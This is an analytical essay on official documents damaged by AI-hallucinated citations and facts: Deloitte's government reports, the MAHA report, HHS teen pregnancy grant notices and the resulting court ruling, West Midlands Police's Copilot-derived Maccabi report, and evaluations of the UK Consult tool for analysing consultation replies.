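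The published correction disclosed only part of Deloitte's AI use. The department had agreed in advance that Deloitte could use AI to help analyse the system's computer code. In its letter of 26 September, Deloitte said it had updated the report's methodology to record that use, but it did not mention using AI on the citations, which had probably caused the errors.

Deloitte wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations. The department also said the substance of the review stood and the recommendations had not changed. That is plausible for the findings on software, since the invented references have no bearing on whether the code is defective. Rudge was reluctant to dismiss the whole report because its conclusions matched other evidence about the system. But he also told *The Guardian* that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with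 five or more real ones, which he took to mean that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

In November 2025 a local news site in Newfoundland and Labrador reported that the province's health workforce plan cited at least four papers that did not exist. The province had paid Deloitte's Canadian firm nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of citations, and it stood by its recommendations. Two months earlier, journalists had found at least 15 invented sources in the province's ten-year education plan, including a film that existed only as a sample reference in a university's style guide.

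### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

On 22 May 2025 a commission led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in American children. It blamed ultra-processed food, chemicals, inactivity and stress, and too much medical treatment. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that at least seven of the 522 citations referred to papers that did not exist.

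NOTUS looked up the papers and wrote to their supposed authors. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, replied that neither she nor her colleagues had written the paper on teenagers' mental health that the commission credited to her. The commission cited two other invented papers to support the claim that drug companies' advertising to the public had increased prescriptions for children, and a fourth to support the claim that doctors overprescribe medicine for childhood asthma.

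Some of the real papers the commission cited did not support its claims. It cited a study of college students for a claim about screens and children's sleep. It also cited a review of antidepressants to show that talking therapy works better than drugs, but one of the researchers told NOTUS that the review did not cover talking therapy.

Other journalists found further signs of careless work. *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* counted at least 21 dead links among the footnotes. The *Post* also found web addresses containing a tag that ChatGPT adds to its references.

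The government quickly replaced the invented papers. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said the substance of the report remained the same. At least one replacement was also wrong. For the claim about talking therapy, the commission now cited an overview by the Dutch psychologist Pim Cuijpers, who told NOTUS that his work covered adults and could not be applied to children.

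The commission published a strategy in September 2025, and the administration announced a crackdown on misleading drug advertising the same day. Kennedy had wanted to ban drug advertising on television since before he took office, so the crackdown can't be blamed on two invented papers, and checking the footnotes would not have prevented it. This is a different problem from a minister changing course after reading a false summary.

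### The notices on teenage pregnancy

A year later, the same department apparently published invented sources again, in documents with legal force. Since 2010 Congress has paid for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which funds local projects. Three quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest to developing and testing new ones.

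On 23 June 2026 HHS published two notices inviting applications for teen pregnancy prevention grants under new rules. The rules required projects to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which means understanding how a healthy body works, including hormones and the menstrual cycle. Three days later HHS began cancelling existing grants. Michigan Public's *Trump administration abruptly cancels grants for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reports that HHS cancelled all but a dozen, worth $66 million.

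In *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), the notice for the larger share of the money, the HHS Office of Population Affairs claimed that girls who receive body literacy education are "much more likely to remain abstinent" than those who don't. It cited two sources. One was a 2004 evaluation from the Life Issues Institute, an anti-abortion group. The other, judging by its title, was a review of how well fertility awareness prevents pregnancy. HHS's own note on that review mentions knowledge and confidence but not abstinence, so a reader could have seen the mismatch on the page itself.

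To support the claim that such education leads to healthier decisions, HHS cited a 2011 *American Journal of Public Health* article on "sex partner concurrency" among adolescents. The citation appears to be an altered version of a real article by the same four researchers, which has nearly the same title but was published in 2002 in a different journal and studied people aged 18 to 39.

Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education organisation sued. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, checked the seven articles HHS had cited across the notices and could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be entirely made up. The other three were not in the journals HHS named, though articles with similar titles had appeared elsewhere. Talmor was not neutral, but anyone can repeat her check, and Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay*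 (2026) points out that the government did not defend the citations.

### What the judge decided in Hennepin County v. HHS

On 19 August 2026 Judge Christopher Cooper blocked the new policy while the case continues. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) runs to 61 pages and covers the citations in one sentence and a supporting quotation. News coverage gave them a large part in the decision. HealthDay reported in its headline that grants had been spared "After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake Sources".

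Cooper was applying the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets American courts overturn "arbitrary and capricious" decisions by government agencies. A decision can be arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be a matter of expert judgement. The agency must also explain its decision. Judges may not overturn a decision just because they prefer a different policy, and Cooper wrote that HHS was "perfectly entitled" to its own views on teenage pregnancy.

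He found several faults with the policy, and only one of them involved the suspect studies:

| What HHS required or did | Main objection | Part played by the citations | Part played by the statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with priorities on "gender ideology", diversity and not "normalizing" teenage sex | HHS did not define the terms | None | Little |
| Abstinence education in every project | HHS did not address evidence that teaching only abstinence doesn't work | None | Congress had set aside a separate $35 million for abstinence |
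| Body literacy in every project | No tested programme centres on it, and HHS gave no reason to require it of everyone | Some | Most of the money must go to proven programmes |
| Warnings about the risks of contraception | HHS ignored evidence against a link with later infertility | None | Little |
| A right for parents to opt out | HHS relied on a ruling about schools, but many projects are elsewhere | None | Opt-outs may prevent a faithful repeat of a proven programme |
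| Shorter grants and no mention of the old evidence review | HHS did not acknowledge or explain the change | None | Little |

Cooper had other grounds even on body literacy. HHS had written in the notice that the country had a "near absence" of standards for teaching it, and a programme that hardly exists can't have proved effective or be repeated. He would almost certainly have reached the same result if HHS had cited no studies at all. Another judge had struck down an earlier version of the policy in October 2025 for vagueness and lack of explanation.

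The statute mattered much more, mainly as the standard Cooper used to judge HHS's reasons. Because Congress had asked for proven programmes, missing evidence was a legal defect and not merely bad practice. A department free to spend the money as it chose could have required body literacy on much weaker grounds. The plaintiffs also argued that the policy directly broke the law that funds the programme. Cooper thought parts of the policy appeared to, but he left that question undecided because the argument that the policy was arbitrary was stronger and was enough for a temporary order.

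The ruling is weaker evidence about the policy's merits. Nearly all of Cooper's evidence on whether abstinence or body literacy education works came from sworn statements by the plaintiffs' side. HHS barely answered them, and said the emergency timetable made a full discussion impossible. Cooper called his conclusions tentative.

The order is also narrower than the headlines implied. In *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy, including through the new notices, until a final ruling. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether they counted as government contracts, and a different court may have sole power over disputes about such contracts. On 22 September 2026, Georgetown Law’s (2026) list of major filings included neither a final ruling nor an appeal. The most recent filing listed, dated 16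 September, was the plaintiffs’ reply on a request to hold the programme’s funds.

### Which documents a court will examine

Cooper could review the notices because they had legal consequences. The government had called the lawsuit premature because HHS had not yet chosen who would receive the money (Education Week, 2026). Cooper answered that the notices already disqualified applicants who did not follow the new rules. The MAHA report had no such effect, and American courts generally review an agency's final actions rather than its reports, so people who doubted the report's citations had to rely on journalists.

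Courts also hold an agency to the reasons it gave at the time. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said not all teaching would have to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper thought this might be sensible, but it contradicted the notices, and a lawyer can't change an agency's reasons afterwards. The same rule would make it hard for HHS to defend the notices with better studies it found later. It would have to issue new notices and explain them. Deloitte and the MAHA commission faced no such rule, so they could change their sources and keep their conclusions.

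This kind of review protects well against a lack of evidence, but less well against a biased selection of real studies. As in the benefit cut example, challengers would first have to find the missing studies. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on how to weigh scientific evidence, so a complaint about omitted studies would be much harder to win.

### Where AI use was admitted

Invented sources look like the work of an LLM, but only Deloitte has admitted using AI on the citations.

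| Document | Evidence that AI was involved | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review for Australia | Deloitte's letter to the Department of Finance | Yes, after journalists asked about the errors |
| Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | Deloitte's public statement | Yes, after a news report |
| The MAHA report | ChatGPT's tag in some web addresses | No. The White House referred the question to HHS, which did not say |
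| The teenage pregnancy notices | The type of error, which Cooper called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations" | No |
| South Africa's draft AI policy (2026) | The type of error | Partly. The responsible minister thought unchecked AI citations were the most plausible explanation |

The tag in the MAHA report is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format references, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote the text or suggested the conclusions. For the grant notices, the only evidence of AI use is the errors themselves. People mix up journals and dates, especially when they copy references from one another, but they rarely make up a complete paper with authors, volume and page numbers. Cooper did not decide how the errors arose, and he didn't need to, because a department is responsible for a false citation whoever or whatever wrote it.

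### Why these errors come to light

A reader can usually show that a paper doesn't exist in a few minutes, with a search engine and perhaps an email to the supposed author. It takes no expertise in the subject, and there is little to argue about afterwards. Rudge recognised a colleague's name, NOTUS looked up titles, and Talmor is a lawyer. Software can do much of the same work by comparing a reference list with databases of published research, although it will wrongly flag some obscure reports and old books. (An invented event, like the football match in a British police report, may come without a reference to look up.)

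Other faults take much more work to prove. To show that Carney's article did not support Deloitte's claim, somebody had to know what Carney had argued. Human researchers also often cite sources that do not support their claims. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled earlier checks and found that about 12% of references to other papers had major errors, such as citing a paper that did not support the statement. Almost none of those errors caused a scandal. Omissions are even harder to prove, because they leave no reference to check.

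The published cases overrepresent errors that outsiders can catch, so they are a poor guide to how often, or how badly, AI damages official documents. Haman and Školník's second test of ChatGPT suggests that invented sources will probably become rarer as officials switch to tools that search for papers instead of recalling them. That is an improvement, but it removes a useful warning sign, because a careless report in which every link works looks much like a careful one.

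An invented source also casts doubt on a document's other citations, because it shows that whoever included it did not open every source before citing it. The seven invented sources in the MAHA report make up only 1.3% of its 522 citations, but they show that the commission had no working check on whether its sources were real, let alone whether they said what it claimed. Such a check might also have found the problems with how the report used the study of college students and the review of antidepressants.

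### When the conclusions stay the same

Deloitte, HHS and the White House all tried to reassure people by saying that the conclusions still stood. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the conclusions were based on.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds on a claim, and the report cites three independent studies that each double the odds. The reader ends at 8 to 1, or 89%. If one of the studies turns out to be invented, the odds should fall to 4 to 1, or 80%. If that study was the only source, the reader's confidence should fall from 67% back to 50%. An author whose confidence doesn't change must have had other evidence or never relied on the study.

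It is reasonable to keep Deloitte's findings on the software, because they came from examining the system and did not depend on the invented books. The legal passages are harder to defend in this way, because their references were supposed to be the evidence.

The MAHA commission's claims about drug advertising and talking therapy also depended on published research. When their sources disappeared, the commission looked for new ones that fitted the existing sentences, but it didn't find a paper that supported the talking therapy claim. This kind of search is biased because it stops at the first study that agrees and ignores those that disagree. The replacement may be real and the claim may be true, but the reader learns only that somebody could find a supporting paper.

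Even without AI, officials and academics often reach their conclusions before they add the footnotes. Sometimes they are right, because they have absorbed the research over many years. An expert who loses a reference can usually name another from memory and say what it found. Footnotes mislead readers when nobody involved has that knowledge, because they make it look as though someone does.

South Africa's government responded differently. In April 2026 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft AI policy after journalists found fictitious sources in its reference list. This delayed the policy, and much of the draft may have been sound, but officials could look at the evidence again before settling on the policy. Deloitte could have provided some of the same opportunity in less time by listing each claim that had lost its source and stating what evidence it had for that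 claim when it first wrote the report.

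## The West Midlands Police report on Maccabi Tel Aviv fans

In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote in a report that the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. That match never took place. The claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

The report was for an advisory group that was considering whether to keep Maccabi's fans out of a match in Birmingham. The group first advised a ban about a week before it received the report, although the headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* described the error as "behind" the decision to ban them.

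### How the group came to advise a ban

Aston Villa were due to host Maccabi in the Europa League on 6 November. Birmingham City Council can attach safety conditions to such matches and takes advice from a Safety Advisory Group of local bodies. The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that the council made the decision on the group's advice, and that the group acted on a police recommendation (Hansard, 2026). The police therefore influenced the decision without making it, much as officials do when they advise a minister.

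Mahmood asked Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, to examine the police's evidence. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gave preliminary findings based on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings.

The force at first planned for Maccabi's fans to attend, but changed its mind after a video call with Dutch police on 1 October and after reading official Dutch reports on Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs who scrutinise the Home Office, describes some initial disorder by Maccabi fans there, followed by a violent and antisemitic response from some local people.

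| Date in 2025 | What the police gave the group | What Cooke found |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October | A spoken briefing | Accurate, apart from the number of Palestinian flags that people burned in Amsterdam |
| 10 October | A letter to the chair | Several inaccurate statements and a one-sided account |
| 16 October | A second spoken briefing, after which the group advised giving Maccabi's fans no tickets | None of the letter's errors |
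| 24 October | A written report | At least eight errors, some of them already in the letter |

The written report followed heavy criticism of the ban, which the prime minister had called "the wrong decision". The group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence so that there could be "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The ban stayed in place. The Jerusalem Post reports that the match went ahead without Maccabi's fans and that there was no major disruption, although police arrested 11 people at demonstrations outside.

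### Eight errors in the written report

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham | No such match took place |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and the force's own records said about 2,000 |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and wrongly stated this as fact |
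| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted Muslim and pro-Palestinian individuals, not the areas where Muslims live |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and attacks on other vehicles |
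| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw a Maccabi fan into a canal, and the attackers were apparently pro-Palestinian |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The invented match got most of the attention, but it was probably one of the less important errors, since the sentence Cooke quotes about it doesn't mention any trouble. The claim about the river was much worse, because it presented an attack on a Maccabi fan as an attack by Maccabi fans.

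The other seven errors all made the disorder look worse or the fans look more dangerous. Ordinary carelessness would probably have produced some mistakes in the fans' favour. Cooke concluded that the police had shown confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits existing beliefs.

Cooke linked only the West Ham match to AI. A month later, the Home Affairs Committee said it had seen confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. It also said an AI search had supplied some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October. The force's written advice therefore contained information from AI before the group first recommended a ban.

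The committee did not identify which claims in the letter came from AI. It gave three examples: a figure of 2,000 Dutch officers on duty, a claim about people being thrown into the river, and a description of the disorder as organised and aimed at Muslims. The first can probably be explained without AI, since the force had recorded the same number after its call with the Dutch police. The other two could have come from Copilot, a misunderstanding on the call or an officer's exaggeration.

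### Did AI cause the ban?

AI output causes a conclusion if people would have decided differently without it, and only supports the conclusion if they would have reached it anyway and use the output to defend it. The West Ham match can't have affected the group's decision on 16 October, because the police had not yet presented it.

The claims about Amsterdam are harder to judge. According to a review by the UK Football Policing Unit, which the committee cites, the force's assessment of Amsterdam was the "tipping point" for recommending a ban. If Copilot supplied part of that assessment, it may have helped cause the recommendation. The account the group heard on 16 October was more accurate than the one in the letter, but Cooke points out that the inaccuracies would still have been in the commanders' minds when they decided what to recommend.

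The order of events suggests that the AI material mostly supported a view the police already held. On 8 October the gold commander, the officer in charge of overall strategy, asked the group to review whether away fans should attend. The next day the chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale" for the force's preference that no away fans attend. The gold commander sent the letter containing the AI material on 10 October. But neither Cooke nor the committee gives the date of the Copilot search, so it may have come before the police formed their preference. They don't quote the prompt either, and if the user asked for examples of trouble, Copilot would probably have produced some.

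The police also had good reasons to worry about the match. In early September they received reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before it. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, defended the ban as a "carefully considered, legitimate and necessary measure", according to Middle East Eye. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part. The force would probably have recommended the same ban without using Copilot.

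False support can still do harm. On 24 October the group had a chance to change its advice, and the police gave it much more material than before, nearly all of it supporting the same conclusion. Removing the West Ham match would have made little difference to the overall evidence, but removing all the errors might have changed it more.

Accurate evidence might also have led the group to consider a different response. Keeping Maccabi's fans away was an obvious solution if they were mainly a danger to others. But if they were also in danger from local people, the police might have thought harder about protecting them, for example by escorting them separately to and from the ground. The committee found that the force had downplayed the threat from local people. The silver commander, who planned the operation, told officers that the decision was "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling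 Maccabi fans".

### The checks that failed

The force had an intelligence unit that should have validated the evidence. Cooke found that some of the material in the written report had never gone through that unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence on the match did not help prepare the report. The silver commander prepared it, and the most senior level of the force approved it.

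Earlier lapses made the evidence harder to check. Nobody recorded the call with the Dutch police, and the officer who took handwritten notes threw them away after writing them up in an email. When the Dutch police later disputed the force's account, nobody could establish what they had said on the call. The force also seems not to have consulted police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently.

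The force also heard too little from people who might have disagreed. Before recommending the ban, it consulted the Community Security Trust, a Jewish charity. The charity's representative warned that a ban would feel like an attack on the Jewish community, but added that he did not speak for Jews in Birmingham. The force consulted local Jewish representatives only after recommending the ban.

The advisory group was supposed to be another check. The Home Affairs Committee criticised it for agreeing to the ban with so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, even though the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. Cooke was more sympathetic, finding that the police had argued so forcefully, with an unusually large number of senior officers at the meetings, that the group had "little or no option" but to agree.

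The chair asked for better evidence, once before the decision and once after it. Each time, the police sent a document with more errors than the briefing before it. Asking for more justification doesn't help much if the same people look for material to support a conclusion they have already reached.

### Why the AI source stayed hidden until January

It was easy to show that the match had never taken place, and MPs were asking Guildford about it by 1 December. But nobody could tell from the sentence in the report where the claim had come from. Guildford blamed "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told the MPs that the force did not use AI and that the claim had come from a Google search.

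He told Cooke's inspectors the same thing about the report, but another person they interviewed in the force said the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter to MPs on 12 January, and the government published Cooke's findings two days later.

According to the committee, the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and Guildford and his assistant chief constable did not initially know about it. Others in the force knew by 6 January but had not told Guildford. The committee concluded that he had not misled it on purpose, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier, but he had still not established where the match came from.

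The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reports that weeks before the false match appeared, an ethics panel had questioned whether the force should use AI at all. Banning AI can make this kind of error harder to trace, because staff who use it without permission have a reason not to mention it.

### Resignation calls and investigations

On 14 January Mahmood told MPs she no longer had confidence in Guildford. He retired within days, saying the "political and media frenzy around his position" had become "detrimental" to the force (Jacques, 2026, *IOPC will not rule out conduct investigations*).

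The committee's February report agreed with Cooke about confirmation bias and found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". The committee could not rule out that politics had influenced the ban, because the group included councillors who had campaigned against the match. It recommended that elected politicians no longer sit on such groups. It also blamed the government for intervening only after the decision, since an earlier private offer of more resources might have led to a different result.

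The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) had opened its own investigation in January. IOPC (2026) announced that the force had referred a senior officer and a staff member over its use of AI. In August the IOPC said it was investigating Guildford and a senior officer who led work on the written report for possible gross misconduct. It was also investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and two other senior officers for less serious misconduct. The IOPC had not decided whether any of the five had a case to answer.

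The IOPC says the report of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". But the group had already advised the ban on 16 October, so the report can only have underpinned the decision to keep it.

The inspectorate published its final report in September, under a new chief inspector, Michelle Skeer. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the inspectorate wants national guidance on intelligence to cover AI, and wants chief constables to put strong quality checks on any intelligence or risk assessment that AI helped to produce. It also wants new guidance for safety advisory groups by the end of 2026. Under that guidance, members would declare any use of AI, and a person would always verify the output.

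### Would human approval have helped?

A rule requiring human approval of AI-assisted advice would have changed very little, because several people had already approved this report. The force's leaders signed off on it, the advisory group considered it, and the council was responsible for the final decision. Any of them could have rejected the reference to the West Ham match, but they apparently didn't know that AI had produced it, and at least the police already believed the conclusion it was meant to support. Similarly, some participants in the Dutch experiments on teachers were more willing to accept a prediction that fitted a stereotype.

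The inspectorate's proposals go beyond requiring approval. Anyone who had to verify the match could have quickly checked a list of past fixtures. But that check depends on someone declaring the use of AI, and a person who had used Copilot without permission might not have declared it. West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, but the ban also relies on people following the rules, and the use of Copilot was already unauthorised.

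A better rule would require someone who did not write the report to check every important claim against its source, whether or not AI was involved. At least three of the other seven errors contradicted documents that the force already had. Its own records gave a much lower number of Dutch officers, and the official Dutch reports contradicted the claims about the river and the injured officers. The intelligence unit could have found these errors in an afternoon if the commanders had sent it the report.

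Checking only the AI-generated material would have missed some of the errors. Guildford admitted to MPs that the figure of 5,000 officers was a "professional assumption". Cooke's inspectors found a likely source. The Dutch commanders said they had mentioned 5,000 officers on the call, but about a different match, in Paris.

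## Consult: AI analysis of public consultations in Britain

The British government runs at least 500 public consultations a year, and two of its teams have built AI tools to sort the replies. Consult comes from the incubator that built Redbox and is meant for all departments. The Department for Transport has its own tool. One person can't check a summary of 50,000 letters from the public against its sources in an afternoon, as they could with a short police report.

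### Why the replies count as evidence

Replies to a public consultation are useful mainly because they contain facts and arguments that officials lacked. If a government consults on licensing lip fillers, a clinic can explain what a licence would cost it, and a customer can describe an injury. One such reply may matter more than a thousand that repeat a slogan. The share of replies that oppose a plan is a poor guide to public opinion, because people choose whether to reply.

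British ministers have no general duty to consult, as Consultation Guru's *Can Ministers deliver their ‘Simplification and Agency’ agenda?* (2026) notes. It quotes a September letter in which senior ministers complained of "an industry of dither and delay". But once a department consults, English courts expect it to consider the replies conscientiously. The minister usually reads only a summary of them, which is why a poor summary was enough for the first decision to close the Independent Living Fund to be overturned.

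### How Consult works

DSIT's transparency record, *Consult*, describes a chain of requests to an LLM, which was GPT-4o in May 2025. The LLM reads the replies to each question in batches and lists the points people make. It then merges similar points and rewords them neutrally. A question about advertising unhealthy food might produce themes such as "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper".

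Officials edit this list. The LLM then assigns each reply to any themes it mentions. A dashboard shows officials how many replies mention each theme, and they can open the originals.

Human analysts work in much the same order, but they usually draw up the themes from a sample of the replies. Consult has the advantage of using all the replies available.

The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) describe how four officials edited the themes over several rounds. The officials split one theme about all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each. They found the work demanding, partly because they could not change the themes after signing them off.

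### What F1 measures

The evaluations mostly report an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the tool's theme assignments that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct assignments that the tool makes, and is the same as sensitivity in screening studies. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect tool scores 1. But a tool can score nearly as well while ignoring a whole group of people. Suppose the replies to a consultation contain 2,000 correct theme assignments, of which 100 belong to a theme that only a minority raised. A tool misses all 100 and makes no other mistake. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1,900 ÷ 2,000 = 0.95, so

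F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.95 ÷ 1.95 ≈ 0.97.

The incubator calculates F1 for each reply and averages the results, which would give 0.95 if every reply contained exactly one theme. Either score would be higher than the tool's overall score for assigning themes in every published evaluation, even though the minister would never learn that the 100 people had raised their point.

### The evaluations

| Consultation or test | How people produced the "correct" answers | Tool's F1 | F1 between people |
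|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures, about 2,000 replies | Six officials split the replies and corrected Consult's assignments | 0.76 | 0.81, in an earlier test |
| Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry | Two groups of experts reviewed replies | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Benefit reform at the DWP | 125 reviewers corrected Consult's assignments | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, 11 questions | People assigned themes without seeing the tool's answers | 0.75 | Not reported as F1 |
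| Transport tool, 7 questions in live use | Researchers corrected the tool's assignments | 0.93 | Not reported as F1 |

The water figures come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, and the benefits figures from the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The transport results are in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

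Consult seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other, but some of the comparisons overstate its reliability. Suppose two officials receive the same draft coding of 100 replies and each changes a different 20. Each official agrees with the draft on 80 replies, but they agree with each other on only 60. The draft would look more reliable than either official, whatever its quality.

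The benefits evaluation has this problem, because both reviewers in its human comparison started from Consult's answers. The 0.82 also comes from a later phase, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. For the water review, the government reported that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because Consult's counts a match with either group.

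People who correct a machine's answers may also leave mistakes in place. The median reviewer in Scotland spent 23 seconds on a reply. The transport department acknowledges this risk and is the only one of the three to publish a full blind test. The score in that test was 0.75, compared with 0.93 in the department's other test. The two tests used different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the bias exactly.

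Officials working independently did somewhat better than the tools. Two transport researchers who separately coded 50 replies had a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.77, compared with 0.60 between the tool and a researcher. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers matched a senior colleague's themes exactly for 70% and 73% of replies, while Consult did so for 62%. The transport tool agreed with paid online workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. These tests were small, and newer models may well do better.

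### Results by theme and by group

Only the Scottish evaluation gives counts for individual themes, and only for one of its six questions. Makinson and colleagues chose that question because it had the fewest themes, and Consult did particularly well on it. Readers can work out from the counts how often Consult found each theme.

| Theme | Replies according to Consult | Replies after officials' corrections | Share of the corrected total that Consult had found |
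|---|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 | 94% |
| B | 277 | 329 | 79% |
| C | 109 | 142 | 75% |
| D | 61 | 62 | 77% |
| E | 68 | 74 | 77% |
| F | 53 | 71 | 59% |
| G | 41 | 57 | 63% |
| H | 11 | 12 | 92% |
| I | 16 | 21 | 62% |
| J | 6 | 10 | 50% |

Consult found 83% of the mentions of the three most common themes, but only 69% for the other seven. It missed half the mentions of theme J, the rarest. To test whether the missed mentions mattered, the evaluation mainly compared rankings of the themes, and theme J came last in both.

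Consult also got the most common theme wrong. It put theme A ahead of theme B by 41 replies, but after the corrections B was ahead by 79. Makinson and colleagues call the effect of such differences on the rankings "negligible" because no theme on this question moved by more than one place, but this change would have given a minister a different answer about the public's main concern.

The benefits evaluation covers 17 questions but reports no scores for individual themes. Its ranking test also excludes themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of replies, on the grounds that rare themes have less influence on the overall interpretation. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a change to disability benefits could seriously harm people with one uncommon condition, and they might never make up 5% of replies.

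Two evaluations report results by group. In the benefits consultation, Consult's F1 was 0.82 both for people who said they had a disability or health condition and for those who said they did not. The transport department compared people by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language, and found no consistent disadvantage. Its data came from about 1,200 paid online participants, only 11 of whom were 70 or over. The department tested how accurately the tool assigned themes, but not whether it was worse at proposing themes that mattered to a particular group.

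These results are reassuring about one kind of bias, in which a tool misreads how certain people write. But a tool could read disabled people's replies accurately on average and still miss one point that mostly disabled people made, and these results would not show that error.

### Is the list of themes right?

An F1 score for assigning replies to themes can't show whether the list is missing a theme. In Scotland, reviewers could mark a reply as "Other" if it made a point the list did not cover. They did so 793 times, for 14% of replies, while Consult did so 47 times. Some of these labels were mistakes or a way to record general opposition.

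When the officials looked again, they found most of the missing points in a longer list that Consult had produced before it merged similar themes. These points were lost when the LLM and the officials shortened the list, and the officials concluded that they should have trusted the longer list more. In the later benefits consultation, reviewers chose "None of the above" for only 4.5% of replies.

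The transport department's blind test is the best evidence on whether people would have found other themes without the tool. People had identified 165 themes across 11 questions, and the tool found 124 of them, or 75%, with a range of 57% to 85% on individual questions. In live use, officials started from the tool's list and edited it, and 90% of the themes on the final list were in the tool's original. Some of that increase probably came from better models and different questions, but some may have come from officials accepting a list that looked complete.

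In the blind test, half of the tool's themes matched none of the themes people had listed. The department did not establish how many of the unmatched themes were real points that people had overlooked and how many were trivial or invented.

To catch missing themes, transport officials read a random sample of replies before they approve the list. For a consultation with 5,000 replies and 15 themes, the department's model suggests starting with 120. That is enough if every theme appears in at least 5% of replies, as the model assumes in this example. For a theme that appears in 1%, which is 50 people, the chance that the sample misses it altogether is

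0.99^120 ≈ 30%.

The department partly addresses this by having its tool look separately for "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy. In live use, the officials' final lists contained 749 of them, compared with 480 main themes. Looking for rare points seems a better use of AI than counting common opinions more exactly, though the department has not tested this search blind.

### The government's reply

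The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* answers such worries by saying that officials will always review the themes and how Consult sorts replies into them, and that people don't always agree about themes either. One Scottish official thought the tool "takes away the bias" because analysts no longer project their own ideas onto the replies.

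Human analysis of consultations can be inconsistent and incomplete. In Consult's early test, the two policy advisers chose exactly the same themes for only 62% of replies, and they made procedural mistakes, such as skipping part of a reply, in 29 of 1,200 cases. For very large consultations, departments sometimes analyse only a sample of replies.

But because an LLM is more consistent than people, its mistakes can affect more replies. If six officials split the replies and one misunderstands a theme, about a sixth of the replies are affected, whereas an LLM that misapplies the theme does so across all of them. On the Scottish question above, more than half of the assignments that reviewers removed were to theme A.

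The promise of human review is also limited. In the same announcement, the government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials manually reviewing every reply. Officials could still spot a badly worded theme on the dashboard but would be unlikely to notice replies that Consult had left out of that theme.

### Campaigns and bots

The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 96% came through campaigns run by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. Where a campaign had asked the same questions as the commission, the commission added the replies to its main analysis and noted where they increased the numbers. It separately considered 970 identical letters from another campaign. Policy experts read each of the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities.

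This division of labour is sensible because a 40-page submission doesn't fit into a few themes. But it meant experts were more likely to read an organisation's arguments in full than a member of the public's.

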